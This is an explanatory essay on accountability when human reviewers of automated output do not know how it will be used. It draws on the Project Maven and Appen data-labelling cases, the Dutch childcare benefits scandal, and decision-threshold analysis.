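# Accountability when the human in the loop does not know how the output will be used

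## What human review is for, and when a reviewer can answer for a decision

Human review of automated output means that a person checks, corrects or approves what a machine has produced before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers favour the practice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found limits on fully automated decisions and an emphasis on human discretion. Human review is appealing partly because somebody should then be able to answer for the result. Whether anybody can depends a good deal on what the reviewer knows.

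Suppose software proposes that two records belong to the same person. The names and birth dates agree, so the clerk reviewing them clicks "confirm" and moves on to the next pair. The clerk doesn't know whether the matches will be used to clean up a mailing list or to cut off benefits to people who seem to have undeclared jobs. If a false match stops someone's payment, the file will show that a person approved the match.

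The clerk is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must act on an automated system's output, or supply part of it, before the process continues. The clerk is also a reviewer, meaning a person an organisation asks to check, confirm, correct or approve an output. Some humans in the loop review nothing, such as someone who clicks on every picture of a pipe to get past a website's robot check.

Scholars disagree about whether a person who has no real effect on a decision counts as a human in the loop. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the term as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm. The definition deliberately includes people who merely rubber-stamp, because the law regularly puts such people into automated processes. Other scholars include only people with meaningful influence over the decision. The wider definition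 is better for studying failures, because the narrower one excludes them. But it needs a companion term, nominal review, for review that formally takes place but could not have changed the result in the cases that matter. For example, a clerk who catches misspelled names but has no way to tell apart two strangers with the same name and birth date provides real review in the easy cases but only nominal review in the dangerous ones.

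### The jobs a human may have

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for the human in the loop, and one person often fills several. The most obvious is correcting errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent them questionnaires at mailboxes they often did not monitor, and began taking their tax refunds and wages if they did not answer, all without human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44 percent of the fraud findings were still wrong, which makes the review a weak check. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because the cases that reached a human may have differed from the rest.

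A person can correct errors only if they have the power to change the result and know enough to recognise a bad one. Often they need to know about the individual case. A program's estimate of the risk of a treatment may be based on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can adjust the estimate, but only if the physician also knows about this assumption.

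Justifying a decision to the person it affects is a different job. Crootof and colleagues point out that the reviewer must understand why the machine produced the result, but doesn't need the power to change it. Without that understanding, the reviewer's explanation is a rationalisation after the fact.

Another argument for human review is that it protects dignity. In the strong version, a human's mere presence shows respect for the person whose case it is, so the reviewer needs no information. The weaker version, which seems more defensible, asks the reviewer to do something for that person, such as hearing an objection or taking unusual circumstances into account, and the reviewer can't do that without knowing the case.

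It can be fair to hold a person liable when they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. But liability can also fall on someone who has none of these, and who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call this person a "liability sponge". Another term is "moral crumple zone".

The other five roles require less understanding, or a different kind. A human may take over when the machine breaks down, slow a process that would otherwise run too fast, keep a job that automation threatens, or help customers deal with the software. The fifth is the "stand-in", whose presence shows that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins. They give no figure, and reviewers of this kind would be hard to count because few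 organisations would describe them that way.

Reviewers can sometimes do their job without knowing how the output will be used, as the person clicking on pipes can. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experimental study of human oversight, makes a similar distinction. It says overseers need knowledge and causal influence if their task is to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes, but limits on both may matter less if their task is to improve performance. Problems arise when an organisation equips a person for one job and later claims they were doing another. For example, an agency might hire the clerk to speed up the matching and then, after a complaint, present the clerk as the claimant's protection against error.

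### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct and the forum can question them and impose consequences. The forum may be a superior, a court, an auditor, a professional tribunal or a journalist. The paper studies European government, but its scheme fits other settings too.

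Giving an account usually has three stages. First, the actor informs the forum about the conduct, with explanations and justifications if something has gone wrong. The forum then asks questions about the adequacy of the information or the legitimacy of the conduct. Finally, it passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to bad publicity. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, even if the actor is not punished, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Transparency is also not enough for accountability, because an agency can publish everything without any particular forum ever examining it.

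A supervisor asks the clerk why they confirmed the pair, and the clerk replies that the names and birth dates agreed. The answer is honest and, as far as the clerk knows, complete. But the supervisor cannot learn from it why that much agreement was enough to stop someone's income, because the clerk never considered that question. If anyone set the standard, it was someone other than the clerk.

### Responsibility and the problem of many hands

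A person can be accountable without being at fault. A minister, for example, may have to answer to parliament for a subordinate's mistake. Moral responsibility for a harm requires more. Philosophers disagree about the details, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) identifies three elements in most accounts: a causal connection with some control over the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. For reviewers, these reduce to two conditions. The control condition, which covers causation and free choice, is that the person could have affected the result. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might follow.

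People seem to link having a choice with having knowledge. In the *Don't blame me* experiment on a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than participants who had a choice. This is evidence of how overseers perceive their role, but it does not settle whether they are right to feel excused.

Both conditions become harder to apply when an organisation divides the work. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a harm to which many people each contributed a part. Thompson (1980) described it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, where the many hands are the officials who contribute to a single policy. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. Nobody in a software company controls every development decision, because separate teams write separate modules and programs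 depend on other programs. Hardware adds faults of its own. The most visible cause of an accident may therefore be far removed from the decision that led to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits her analysis and argues that machine learning adds a further difficulty, because one company trains a model for general use, another applies it to a specific task, and it is unclear which of them should have checked that the model suited the task.

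The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, is the standard case. It massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator testified that she had become used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She was closest to the harm, but the messages gave her no usable sign of it. She tended to ignore them, and so missed the moment when the machine was set to overdose a patient.

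Her position shows that dividing the work can separate control from knowledge, which counting the people involved would not reveal. The clerk controls the match but does not know how it will be used, while the officer who stops payments knows the use but assumes the match has been checked. Each satisfies one condition and can say the other person was responsible for the rest. Adding a second clerk would not help if that clerk saw the same screen.

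In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) thinks that individuals are excused too easily in such cases. He considers the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it excuses one person, it excuses each of the others in turn, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. A clerk whom the agency could replace in a minute still helped to cause the stopped payment, because that clerk's click released the match. But if the software goes ahead whatever the clerk clicks, the approval has no effect on the outcome.

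Thompson also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. In the opinion piece *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) complains that social networks expect content moderators to carry responsibility without giving them any power. In Clyde's account, software flags suspect posts and chooses which of them to send to a moderator, who ticks boxes that correspond to removal policies. But moderators do have some power. A moderator can reasonably answer for a decision about one post, though not for what the platform as a whole promotes. For failures on that larger scale, Thompson looks to the people with the authority and knowledge to change a flawed process. In the clerk's case, that would include whoever decided what the screen should show.

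A forum that faces the problem of many hands can also hold the organisation liable as a body, call the most senior official to account, pick any member to answer, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Bovens considers the last option the fairest morally. That option also depends most on finding out who knew what.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

These ideas about responsibility lead to a test of whether a reviewer can do any good. Sterz and colleagues assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

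- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is a right to object in an office that ignores objections by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist, what each would lead to and which result is most desirable. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
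- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove this, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the top-ranked candidates has a reason to neglect the first duty.

On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also means well. If an organisation keeps a reviewer uninformed, the reviewer cannot reduce the risk and, by the same reasoning, is not responsible for failing to.

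That may be too generous, because the second condition as worded concerns what the overseer actually knows, so a reviewer who could have asked but chose not to would escape responsibility. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and the knowledge condition includes the words "should have known" for the same reason. Sterz and colleagues also admit that "sufficient" is vague, but defend the vagueness, arguing that different settings require different amounts of power and knowledge.

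Later work has built on the four conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds principles from the psychology of work, suggesting that motivating jobs make fitting intentions more likely. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. They would also divide oversight into layers, with one person correcting single outputs as they appear, others watching for patterns over weeks, and others enforcing the rules. On that view, no single reviewer has to know everything, but the information has to reach someone who can act on it and can contact the reviewer.

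### What a reviewer may not know

"Epistemic access" covers four kinds of information: purpose, grounds, use and outcome. A reviewer can be well informed about one and ignorant of another, and each gap damages a different part of accountability.

Purpose is what the whole system is meant to achieve, and for whom. A clerk who does not know whether the output will be used for a mailing list or a fraud investigation does not know the system's purpose. The clerk can still explain an approval by describing which details agreed, but cannot justify it, because that would require showing that it was good enough for the purpose.

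Grounds are the evidence and reasons behind a particular output. If the screen showed only the word "match", without the two records, the clerk could tell a forum that the approval took place but could no longer explain why the match seemed right, even under further questioning. Paying more attention would not have helped, which distinguishes this gap from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself.

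Downstream use, or use for short, is what other people or systems do with the output after review. It can vary while the purpose stays the same. In one benefit office, a confirmed match leads an officer to telephone the claimant; in another, it stops the payment overnight. A clerk who expects a telephone call may reasonably approve a doubtful match. If the payment stops instead, the forum has difficulty at the judgement stage. The clerk helped to cause a harm, but the knowledge condition fails unless the clerk should have found out that the payment would stop.

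Outcome is what happened as a result, including whether the output proved wrong. Say the claimant shows that the second record belongs to a stranger and gets the money back two months later, and nobody tells the clerk. No reviewer can know the outcome at the moment of approval, so not knowing it does not excuse the original approval. But never learning it affects the thousands of approvals that follow. Accountability works partly by anticipation, as Bovens notes, because people who expect a forum's judgement adjust their conduct beforehand. A clerk who never hears of a mistake cannot adjust in response to it. The forum may not hear of it either. If the office that repays the claimant never traces the error back to the match, no one will ask the clerk about it.

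## How reviewers come to work without knowing the purpose

Ordinary business practices can leave a reviewer without context in four main ways, even when no one means to deceive them. A firm may split the work into tasks too small to show what they are for, a client may stay anonymous, a flag or score may reach the reviewer without the reasons for it, or someone may take an output that people produced for one purpose and use it for another. Several of these can happen to the same piece of work.

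### Work in small pieces

Data labelling is a clear example of how firms divide up work. A program that recognises objects in pictures has to learn from pictures in which a person has already marked the objects. Labelling firms split the marking into short tasks and often pay by the piece.

*‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’* (Miceli, 2025) describes Fatma, a young Syrian refugee who worked on satellite images in Sofia in 2019. She divided the images into regions, separating trees from bushes and cars from people, roads and buildings, and labelled each object. Miceli asked whether the images might show Syria. Fatma thought the buildings and vehicles looked familiar, and said she hoped the work wasn't for weapons. Neither of them could tell from the screen whether it was, because a map-maker and a weapons manufacturer could both use the same labels.

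Fatma's manager knew more. The manager said that the labelling company turned down work related to warfare and that this client was a European firm that developed autopilots for air transport. The client's website confirmed the air transport work but also advertised the technology for drones, including for surveillance. The manager may have been entirely honest. A company that screens its orders still depends on what each client tells it, and a client may describe only the current order.

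Not knowing the purpose can also make the task itself harder. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* gives the example of instructions to label clothing that a human might wear. It isn't obvious whether clothing reflected in a mirror counts, or a suit of armour. A worker who knew what the labels were for could make a sensible guess, but one who doesn't know depends on rules that grow longer as developers think of new cases.

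### Project Maven and the anonymous client

The best-documented case of an anonymous client is Project Maven. The US Defense Department had hired Google to develop software that would help Air Force analysts sort thousands of hours of drone video and choose targets. According to emails that The Intercept obtained, Google sent raw satellite images and labelling instructions in October 2017 to CrowdFlower (later renamed Figure Eight), a firm that distributes small online tasks to workers around the world. The workers marked buildings, trees and other objects so that Google's program could learn to tell them apart, and engineers improved the instructions over the next month. The Pentagon wanted its staff to be able to click on a building and see the people and vehicles associated with it.

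So the workers received instructions, which were even revised for them, but were not told the purpose of the work. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, told The Intercept in 2018 that the workers had not known they were working for Google or for the military. He said clients could choose to identify themselves but usually stayed anonymous.

One former worker said that people usually got a reason for a task, such as drawing boxes around a product to help machines recognise it. This kind of reason describes a technical aim, which is easy to mistake for a purpose. Workers on Maven could truthfully have been told that they were helping a machine recognise buildings, without learning anything that might make them hesitate.

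The labellers supplied training data and did not approve strikes, then or in the military's later use of Maven. Figure Eight marketed its service as "human-in-the-loop", which is accurate in the wide sense that the process needed the workers' labels. But one worker's labels were a small part of the training data, and removing them would probably have changed little. The control condition is therefore only weakly met here too. Telling the labellers everything would have given them the chance to refuse the work, but it would not have made them answerable for a strike.

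Once Google's own employees learned about the project, several resigned, and others demanded that the company give up "warfare technology" altogether. Executives said the contract was worth only $9 million, although internal documents showed that Google expected it to grow to $250 million. After the protest, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, but it did not promise to stay out of military work.

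Pleskow knew of no similar discontent among Figure Eight's workers, even after the press had revealed the project. Perhaps they didn't mind, but they were contractors in countries including Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, each doing separate tasks, and a worker who had outlined buildings had no obvious way to find out whether the work was for Maven. Workers who didn't know they had contributed to the project couldn't object to their part in it. Google's staff also had more bargaining power, so the difference in knowledge can't explain the whole difference in protest.

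### What data workers learn about clients now

More recent reporting describes much the same practice at Appen, an Australian company that reports a workforce of a million people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism examined the company in February 2026, and its findings appear in the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026). Appen held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020, mostly for language data, and told none of its gig workers that they might be working for the US military.

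Ismail, who had left Somalia as a child, transcribed Somali recordings for Appen from a refugee camp in Kenya between 2015 and 2018. The clips might last two minutes and came in no particular order, so one might be about a market and the next about security in a city. Appen's platform hid even the project manager's name. Ismail and his friends used to ask each other what the recordings were about, but never reached an answer. The reporters could not establish whether his tasks had anything to do with a defence contract, so the case shows only that workers could not rule out a military purpose.

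Appen's managers were not much better informed. All nine former managers the reporters interviewed said the company closely guarded the specifics of its military projects. One, who ran teams of Somali workers, understood the technical aims but did not always know why a client wanted the data. On one project he had an uneasy feeling that he was part of a war somewhere, but he could not get further answers, so a worker who questioned him would have learned little.

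The secrecy of the old Appen contracts continues today. According to Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable*, data-work platforms very commonly leave out the final client and give projects a nickname or a brief description. Workers must often sign a non-disclosure agreement when they accept a task. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that the Data Labelers Association in Kenya is campaigning against these agreements. The association's president, Joan Kinyua, told the Appen investigation that companies should disclose whom the workers are working for and why, because people who later learn that a project endangered others keep blaming themselves.

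It is unclear how many data workers know who their client is. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. 87 percent said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and 54 percent worried about AI's role in surveillance, but the headline results do not include how many knew who they were working for. Some do know, since one interviewee rates search results for Google.

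Clients, by contrast, can see a good deal about the workers. The research organisation SOMO points out that workers on crowdwork platforms get paid only if the client approves their work. In Bovens's terms, the client is a forum that can impose a consequence on the worker, who may not know who the client is.

### A score without reasons

Officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal knew whom they worked for but not why particular claims had been selected for their review. The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, and the benefits agency later recovers any excess. From April 2013 to November 2019, the agency used a "risk classification model" to choose which housing and childcare benefit claims an official should examine by hand.

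According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, the selection took place once a month, before the agency paid out. Staff had built the model from claims that officials had earlier found correct or incorrect. It compared new and changed claims with those earlier ones, using indicators such as income, number of children, distance between home and childcare, and whether the claimant had Dutch citizenship. It gave each claim a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2. The highest-scoring claims went to officials, as many as there was staff to handle, so a claim that was not examined in a busy month might have been examined in a quiet one.

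The officials did not know why a claim had come to them and did not see its score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports the same, drawing on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. An official checked the claim against the legal requirements and asked the claimant for documents if something seemed wrong.

The officials did review whether the family was entitled to the money, but they reviewed the selection only in name. They could not check whether the score rested on wrong data, or whether the distance to the nursery had an innocent explanation that the model could not take into account. Hiding the score may have protected officials from its influence, but it also prevented them from seeing that a claimant's lack of Dutch citizenship had raised it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority, later ruled that this use of nationality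 was unlawful and discriminatory. If the indicator had been on the screen, anyone who processed these claims might have objected years earlier.

Some of what went wrong had causes other than missing grounds. Amnesty International found that parents who asked which document was missing, or which detail was false, often got no answer. An official who had examined the claim should have been able to answer without knowing the score. The law was also harsh, since a family could lose the whole benefit over a missing signature or a late contribution. Amnesty also reports that the tax authorities had to recover enough money to pay for their new detection methods.

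Being selected had consequences before an official had decided anything. Amnesty says payments were suspended immediately. But according to the ministry, only new claimants waited for their money, sometimes for several months, while people who already received a benefit kept the old amount and waited only for the increase. If the documents didn't arrive, or the agency failed to record them properly, the official could wrongly cut the benefit.

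Those decisions then became new examples of correct and incorrect claims for training the model. An official who cut a benefit because of a lost document was also teaching the model to treat similar claims as incorrect. The agency added some randomly chosen claims to the examples, which would have reduced the distortion but not removed it. The ministry conceded that staff had evaluated the model's technical performance and its yield, but had not thought enough about its purpose or its output as a whole.

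According to the benefits agency's own study, Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the model selected almost 93,000 claims, about 26,000 of them for childcare. Officials, who worked without the model's reasons, reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of cases. That rate doesn't prove that the claims contained errors or that the officials could review them well without those reasons. In a sample of 600 selected childcare claims, officials sent 448 letters asking for information and received no complete answer to 221. They sent a reminder in only 71 of those cases, although the law required one before the agency could stop a benefit.

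The agency also compared 1,200 claims that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks, and found no sign that officials had treated those selected by the model more harshly. This is some evidence that the harshness came from the rules and habits of the whole agency, but it is little help in judging what officials would have caught if they had known why a claim was selected. The researchers chose not to judge whether any selection or decision had been right, and the comparison group for housing benefit turned out to be unsuitable.

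The model was also only part of the scandal. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud and that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected families from their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model selected the claims of more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom have been officially recognized as victims.

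Dutch public bodies still use automated selection. For *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) held group interviews with eleven of them. Many insisted that selection has no effect on how an official judges a file. The study did not test this, and even if they are right, an official can judge a file fairly and still be unable to question why it was selected. Some of the bodies were still working out which selection tools they had, so they could hardly have explained those tools to their reviewers.

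### An output that changes its purpose

A reviewer may know the purpose of an output until someone else gives it a new one. The Dutch model was meant to find claims with a high risk of error, so that families would not run up large debts. The parliamentary inquiry of 2024 found that the authorities had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. They also used the scores for purposes other than choosing which claims to examine, although the accountancy firm PwC found that sharing the scores with partner organisations had not directly led to cuts.

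An official's finding about how much a parent owed could also become a judgement about the parent's honesty. For some periods, a debt above a certain amount automatically brought the label "intent or gross negligence". Amnesty International gives the threshold as €3,000 for parents whom officials had already flagged as fraudsters, and says nobody verified the label. Parents who had it could not repay in instalments. The agency attached the label to 3,085 of the roughly 26,000 childcare claims that the model had selected.

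In data work, reuse can be the business model. Appen built up a catalogue of speech and text and sold it to companies that developed language software, and one of its military contracts was for a database of Somali telephone conversations. When a worker transcribes a recording for such a catalogue, the eventual buyer may not exist yet, so the company may not know the purpose either. Promising to tell workers the purpose at the start would achieve little unless the company also restricted later sales, or at least told workers what kinds of buyer it accepted.

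### What workers do when they know the purpose

*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) reports an experiment on whether knowing the purpose of a task changes how people work. The researchers hired 2,471 people from the United States and India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, without telling them that they were in an experiment. All of the workers were asked to click on the centre of every cell in a medical image. The first image paid 10 cents, and each further image paid a cent less, down to 2 cents.

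Chandler and Kapelner randomly divided the workers into three groups. They told the first group that its task was to mark tumour cells to help cancer researchers, and thanked the workers for it. They told the second group only that its task was to mark "objects of interest". They gave the third group the same instructions as the second, but warned that nobody would keep its work.

| What workers heard | Workers | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked accurately |
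|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping cancer researchers | 845 | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
| No purpose | 798 | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
| No purpose, work discarded | 828 | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

Accuracy here means the share of cells that a worker marked to within two pixels of the centre. Knowing the purpose made people more likely to take part and raised the share who labelled five or more images by almost a quarter, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. The warning that the work would be thrown away did not clearly change how much people did, but they did it less carefully. Their accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points in an analysis that counts every image.

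The third group is the most interesting for human review because these workers knew their output would not be used. A reviewer who suspects that an office ignores objections might become careless in a similar way, though this is an extrapolation from a task that involved clicking on cells. The experiment also has problems. More people dropped out of the third group, which makes its accuracy hard to compare, and those who finished did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than the second group did. Some workers who were not told the purpose also guessed that the objects were cells.

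The small effect on accuracy is weak evidence that withholding the purpose is harmless. A cell has the same centre whether the client is a hospital or a game developer, so the experiment could not detect mistakes that come from misunderstanding what the work is for. It also did not include a purpose that workers might find objectionable.

A difference in pay may help explain why disclosure is so uneven. Workers told the task was related to cancer worked for an average of $1.34 an hour, against $1.41 for those given no purpose. Clients can get more work for less money by announcing an attractive purpose, but they have reason to withhold an unpopular one. This is consistent with the account of another former Figure Eight worker, who recalled that the platform typically identified clients only when the work was for academic studies.

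### Reasons for secrecy

Organisations have legitimate reasons to withhold context, but each reason justifies keeping only certain facts from certain people. In practice, the secrecy often extends to other facts and people.

Commercial confidentiality is the usual defence in data work. According to Miceli, AI companies say that secrecy protects their competitive edge. That concern can justify hiding a client's name and product plans from rivals, and from a large, changing group of workers who might pass them on. It is a poor reason to hide the kind of use, because a rival learns little from the words "satellite images, for surveillance". In a very small market even that description might identify the client, but a labelling firm could still let its workers opt out of defence work in general. Companies normally use non-disclosure agreements so that they can share confidential information with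 the people who sign, but data workers sign them and still aren't told how their work will be used.

Security justifies more secrecy. The Appen investigation found references to a US spy plane in the contracts but could not find out what the software on board did with the data, and an air force has good reason to keep that from the public and from gig workers. It has less reason to hide that a recording may go to a military client. If even this could expose an operation, for example by revealing an interest in one dialect, the client could use people with security clearance instead of refugees who do not know what they are joining. Even when something has to be kept secret from a million workers, the project's manager and an inspector with clearance can still be told.

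Privacy can justify removing the names, faces or addresses of people in the data from the reviewer's screen, but not hiding the purpose of the review. In 2022, Roomba users learned from anonymous Venezuelan data workers that the vacuum cleaners had taken pictures of them at home, which human workers then looked at. Privacy can conflict with a reviewer's need for information, as when the clerk from the matching office needs an address to tell two strangers apart. But the Dutch officials already had the family's claim in front of them, so hiding why it was selected did not protect the family's privacy.

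Preventing evasion is the most plausible reason for secrecy at an agency that looks for fraud. If claimants know that a figure triggers a check, some will stay just below it. This can justify hiding exact thresholds from claimants while the agency is using them. It is a weaker reason to hide the use of facts that people cannot easily change, such as their citizenship or the number of their children. It hardly justifies keeping information from the officials, unless the agency expects them to leak it. Courts and regulators need the information because claimants don't have it.

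The Dutch ministry seems to have decided that so much secrecy was unnecessary. In 2021 it tested a replacement for the model on 500 housing benefit claims. The new system might select a claim because the rent had changed three times in quick succession, which can mean the claimant doesn't know which figure to enter. The official knows why the claim was selected, tells the claimant, and can ask about the rent.

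## Why the right decision depends on what the output will be used for

Reviewers are seldom certain that an output is correct, but they usually have to approve or reject it. How sure they need to be before approving it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, which depends on how the output will be used. Decision theory has a short formula for how sure they need to be.

### The decision threshold

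A reviewer can mistakenly approve a wrong output (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, C_FN the cost of a false negative, and p the probability that the output is correct. Costs can be in money, but Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also counts wasted time and the severity of an illness.

If the reviewer approves, the output is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the reviewer rejects, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Approving is therefore better when

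(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the reviewer should approve when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The decision threshold is the level of confidence above which a reviewer should approve an output. It is 0.5 if a false positive and a false negative are equally bad, and 0.9 if a false positive is nine times as bad. Only the ratio matters, so the threshold stays the same if both mistakes become twice as bad.

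"More likely than not" is therefore the right standard only when the two mistakes are equally bad. Elkan points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In his illustration, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2 percent. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, which he counts as a $20 loss, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On these figures, the bank should approve a $20 payment if it is at least 66 percent sure that the payment is legitimate, but for a $1,000 payment it needs to be 96 percent sure. A clerk who could see everything about a payment except the amount would not know how sure to be before approving it.

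### One face match, two uses

Suppose software compares a face from a security camera with a collection of photographs and proposes a match. A reviewer looks at the two pictures and estimates a 0.6 probability that they show the same person. Police have made arrests after face matches, but the numbers here are invented.

In the first use, the match is a lead, and a detective will check whether the person was near the scene. A false lead wastes an afternoon, a loss of 1. Missing a true lead may leave the crime unsolved, a loss of 4. In the second use, the match is the grounds for an arrest. Arresting the wrong person is a loss of 99, while rejecting a true match is a loss of only 1, because the police can keep looking for other evidence.

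| Use | C_FP | C_FN | Threshold | Expected cost of approving at p = 0.6 | Expected cost of rejecting at p = 0.6 | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 2.4 | Approve |
| Grounds for arrest | 99 | 1 | 0.99 | 39.6 | 0.6 | Reject |
| Unknown, but 90% are leads | 10.8 | 3.7 | 0.74 | 4.32 | 2.22 | Reject |

The reviewer sees the same two pictures in every row. Looking at them more carefully might change p, but the reviewer still would not know which threshold applies.

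The last row is for a reviewer who knows only that police use 90 percent of matches as leads and 10 percent as grounds for arrest. This reviewer can do no better than average the losses across the two uses. The average loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.8 for a false positive and 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 for a false negative, so the threshold is 10.8 / 14.5, or about 0.74. The reviewer therefore rejects the match whatever its use, which is the wrong decision for the 90 percent of matches used as leads. The average loss is 2.22 per match, compared with 0.42 for a reviewer who learns the use each time.

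At p = 0.9, the same policy leads to the opposite error. The reviewer approves every match, including those that lead to an arrest, even though approving those has an expected loss of 9.9 and rejecting them only 0.9. The right decision depends on the use whenever p is between 0.20 and 0.99.

Arrests are a tenth of the uses but account for 9.9 of the 10.8 points in the average harm from a false positive. A rare but serious use can therefore determine the standard for all the others. If leads made up more than about 95 percent of uses, it would be better to approve matches at 0.6, but the reviewer would then also be approving arrests at 0.6. General statistics about use are a poor substitute for knowing how a particular match will be used.

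### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the reviewer's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 60 percent of the matches rated 0.6 are correct. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that a fixed threshold cannot guarantee error rates when the probabilities are badly calibrated. Elkan gives naive Bayesian classifiers as an example of poor calibration. These simple prediction programs tend to rank cases in the right order but put the probabilities too close to 0 or 1. People can be miscalibrated too, and a reviewer who never learns the outcome cannot check their own calibration.

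Calibration also depends on where the cases come from. Elkan derives a formula for adjusting a probability when the share of true cases changes. Suppose the face-matching software was calibrated on proposed matches of which half were true, and the police use it on footage of crowds, where only one in ten is true. If true and false matches otherwise look the same as before, a match that the software gives a 0.6 probability of being true has a probability of only about 0.14, which is too low even for a lead. A reviewer who doesn't know the use may therefore have the wrong probability as well as the wrong threshold.

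This also assumes that somebody knows how bad each kind of error is. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) observes that the right threshold is uncertain in many health care and criminal law decisions, although people often treat it as fixed and known. Nobody can show that a wrongful arrest is exactly 99 times as bad as a missed one, but a rough idea is often enough. At p = 0.6, rejecting the match as grounds for arrest is right as long as a wrongful arrest is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed one. It is harder to agree on whose harm to count, because a wrongful arrest that wastes an afternoon for the police can put someone else in a cell overnight.

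Finally, the formula allows only yes or no, while a real reviewer may be able to request a better picture, get a second opinion, or ask what the match is for. At p = 0.6, knowing the use would save an average of 1.8 points per match (2.22 − 0.42), so the reviewer should ask if the burden of asking is less than that.

### Could the reviewer just report the probability?

A good objection is that the reviewer could report "0.6" and leave the choice to whoever uses the match. The detective would follow it up, while the officer considering an arrest would not act on it, and the reviewer would not need to know about either use. Elkan recommends a similar division for software, which should estimate probabilities first and take account of the consequences of each decision afterwards. Reporting a probability would also suit an organisation with good reasons to keep the use secret from its reviewers.

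Having the reviewer report a probability works if the number reaches the person who decides. Often the reviewer can only click "confirm" or "reject", so the next person sees a confirmed match but can't tell whether the reviewer was 60 or 99 percent sure. If the next step is automatic, as when a benefit payment stops overnight, someone must choose a suitable threshold beforehand, because nobody will be there to weigh the number. A human user needs to know what the number is a probability of, have some idea of how bad each kind of mistake would be, and be willing to decide on that basis.

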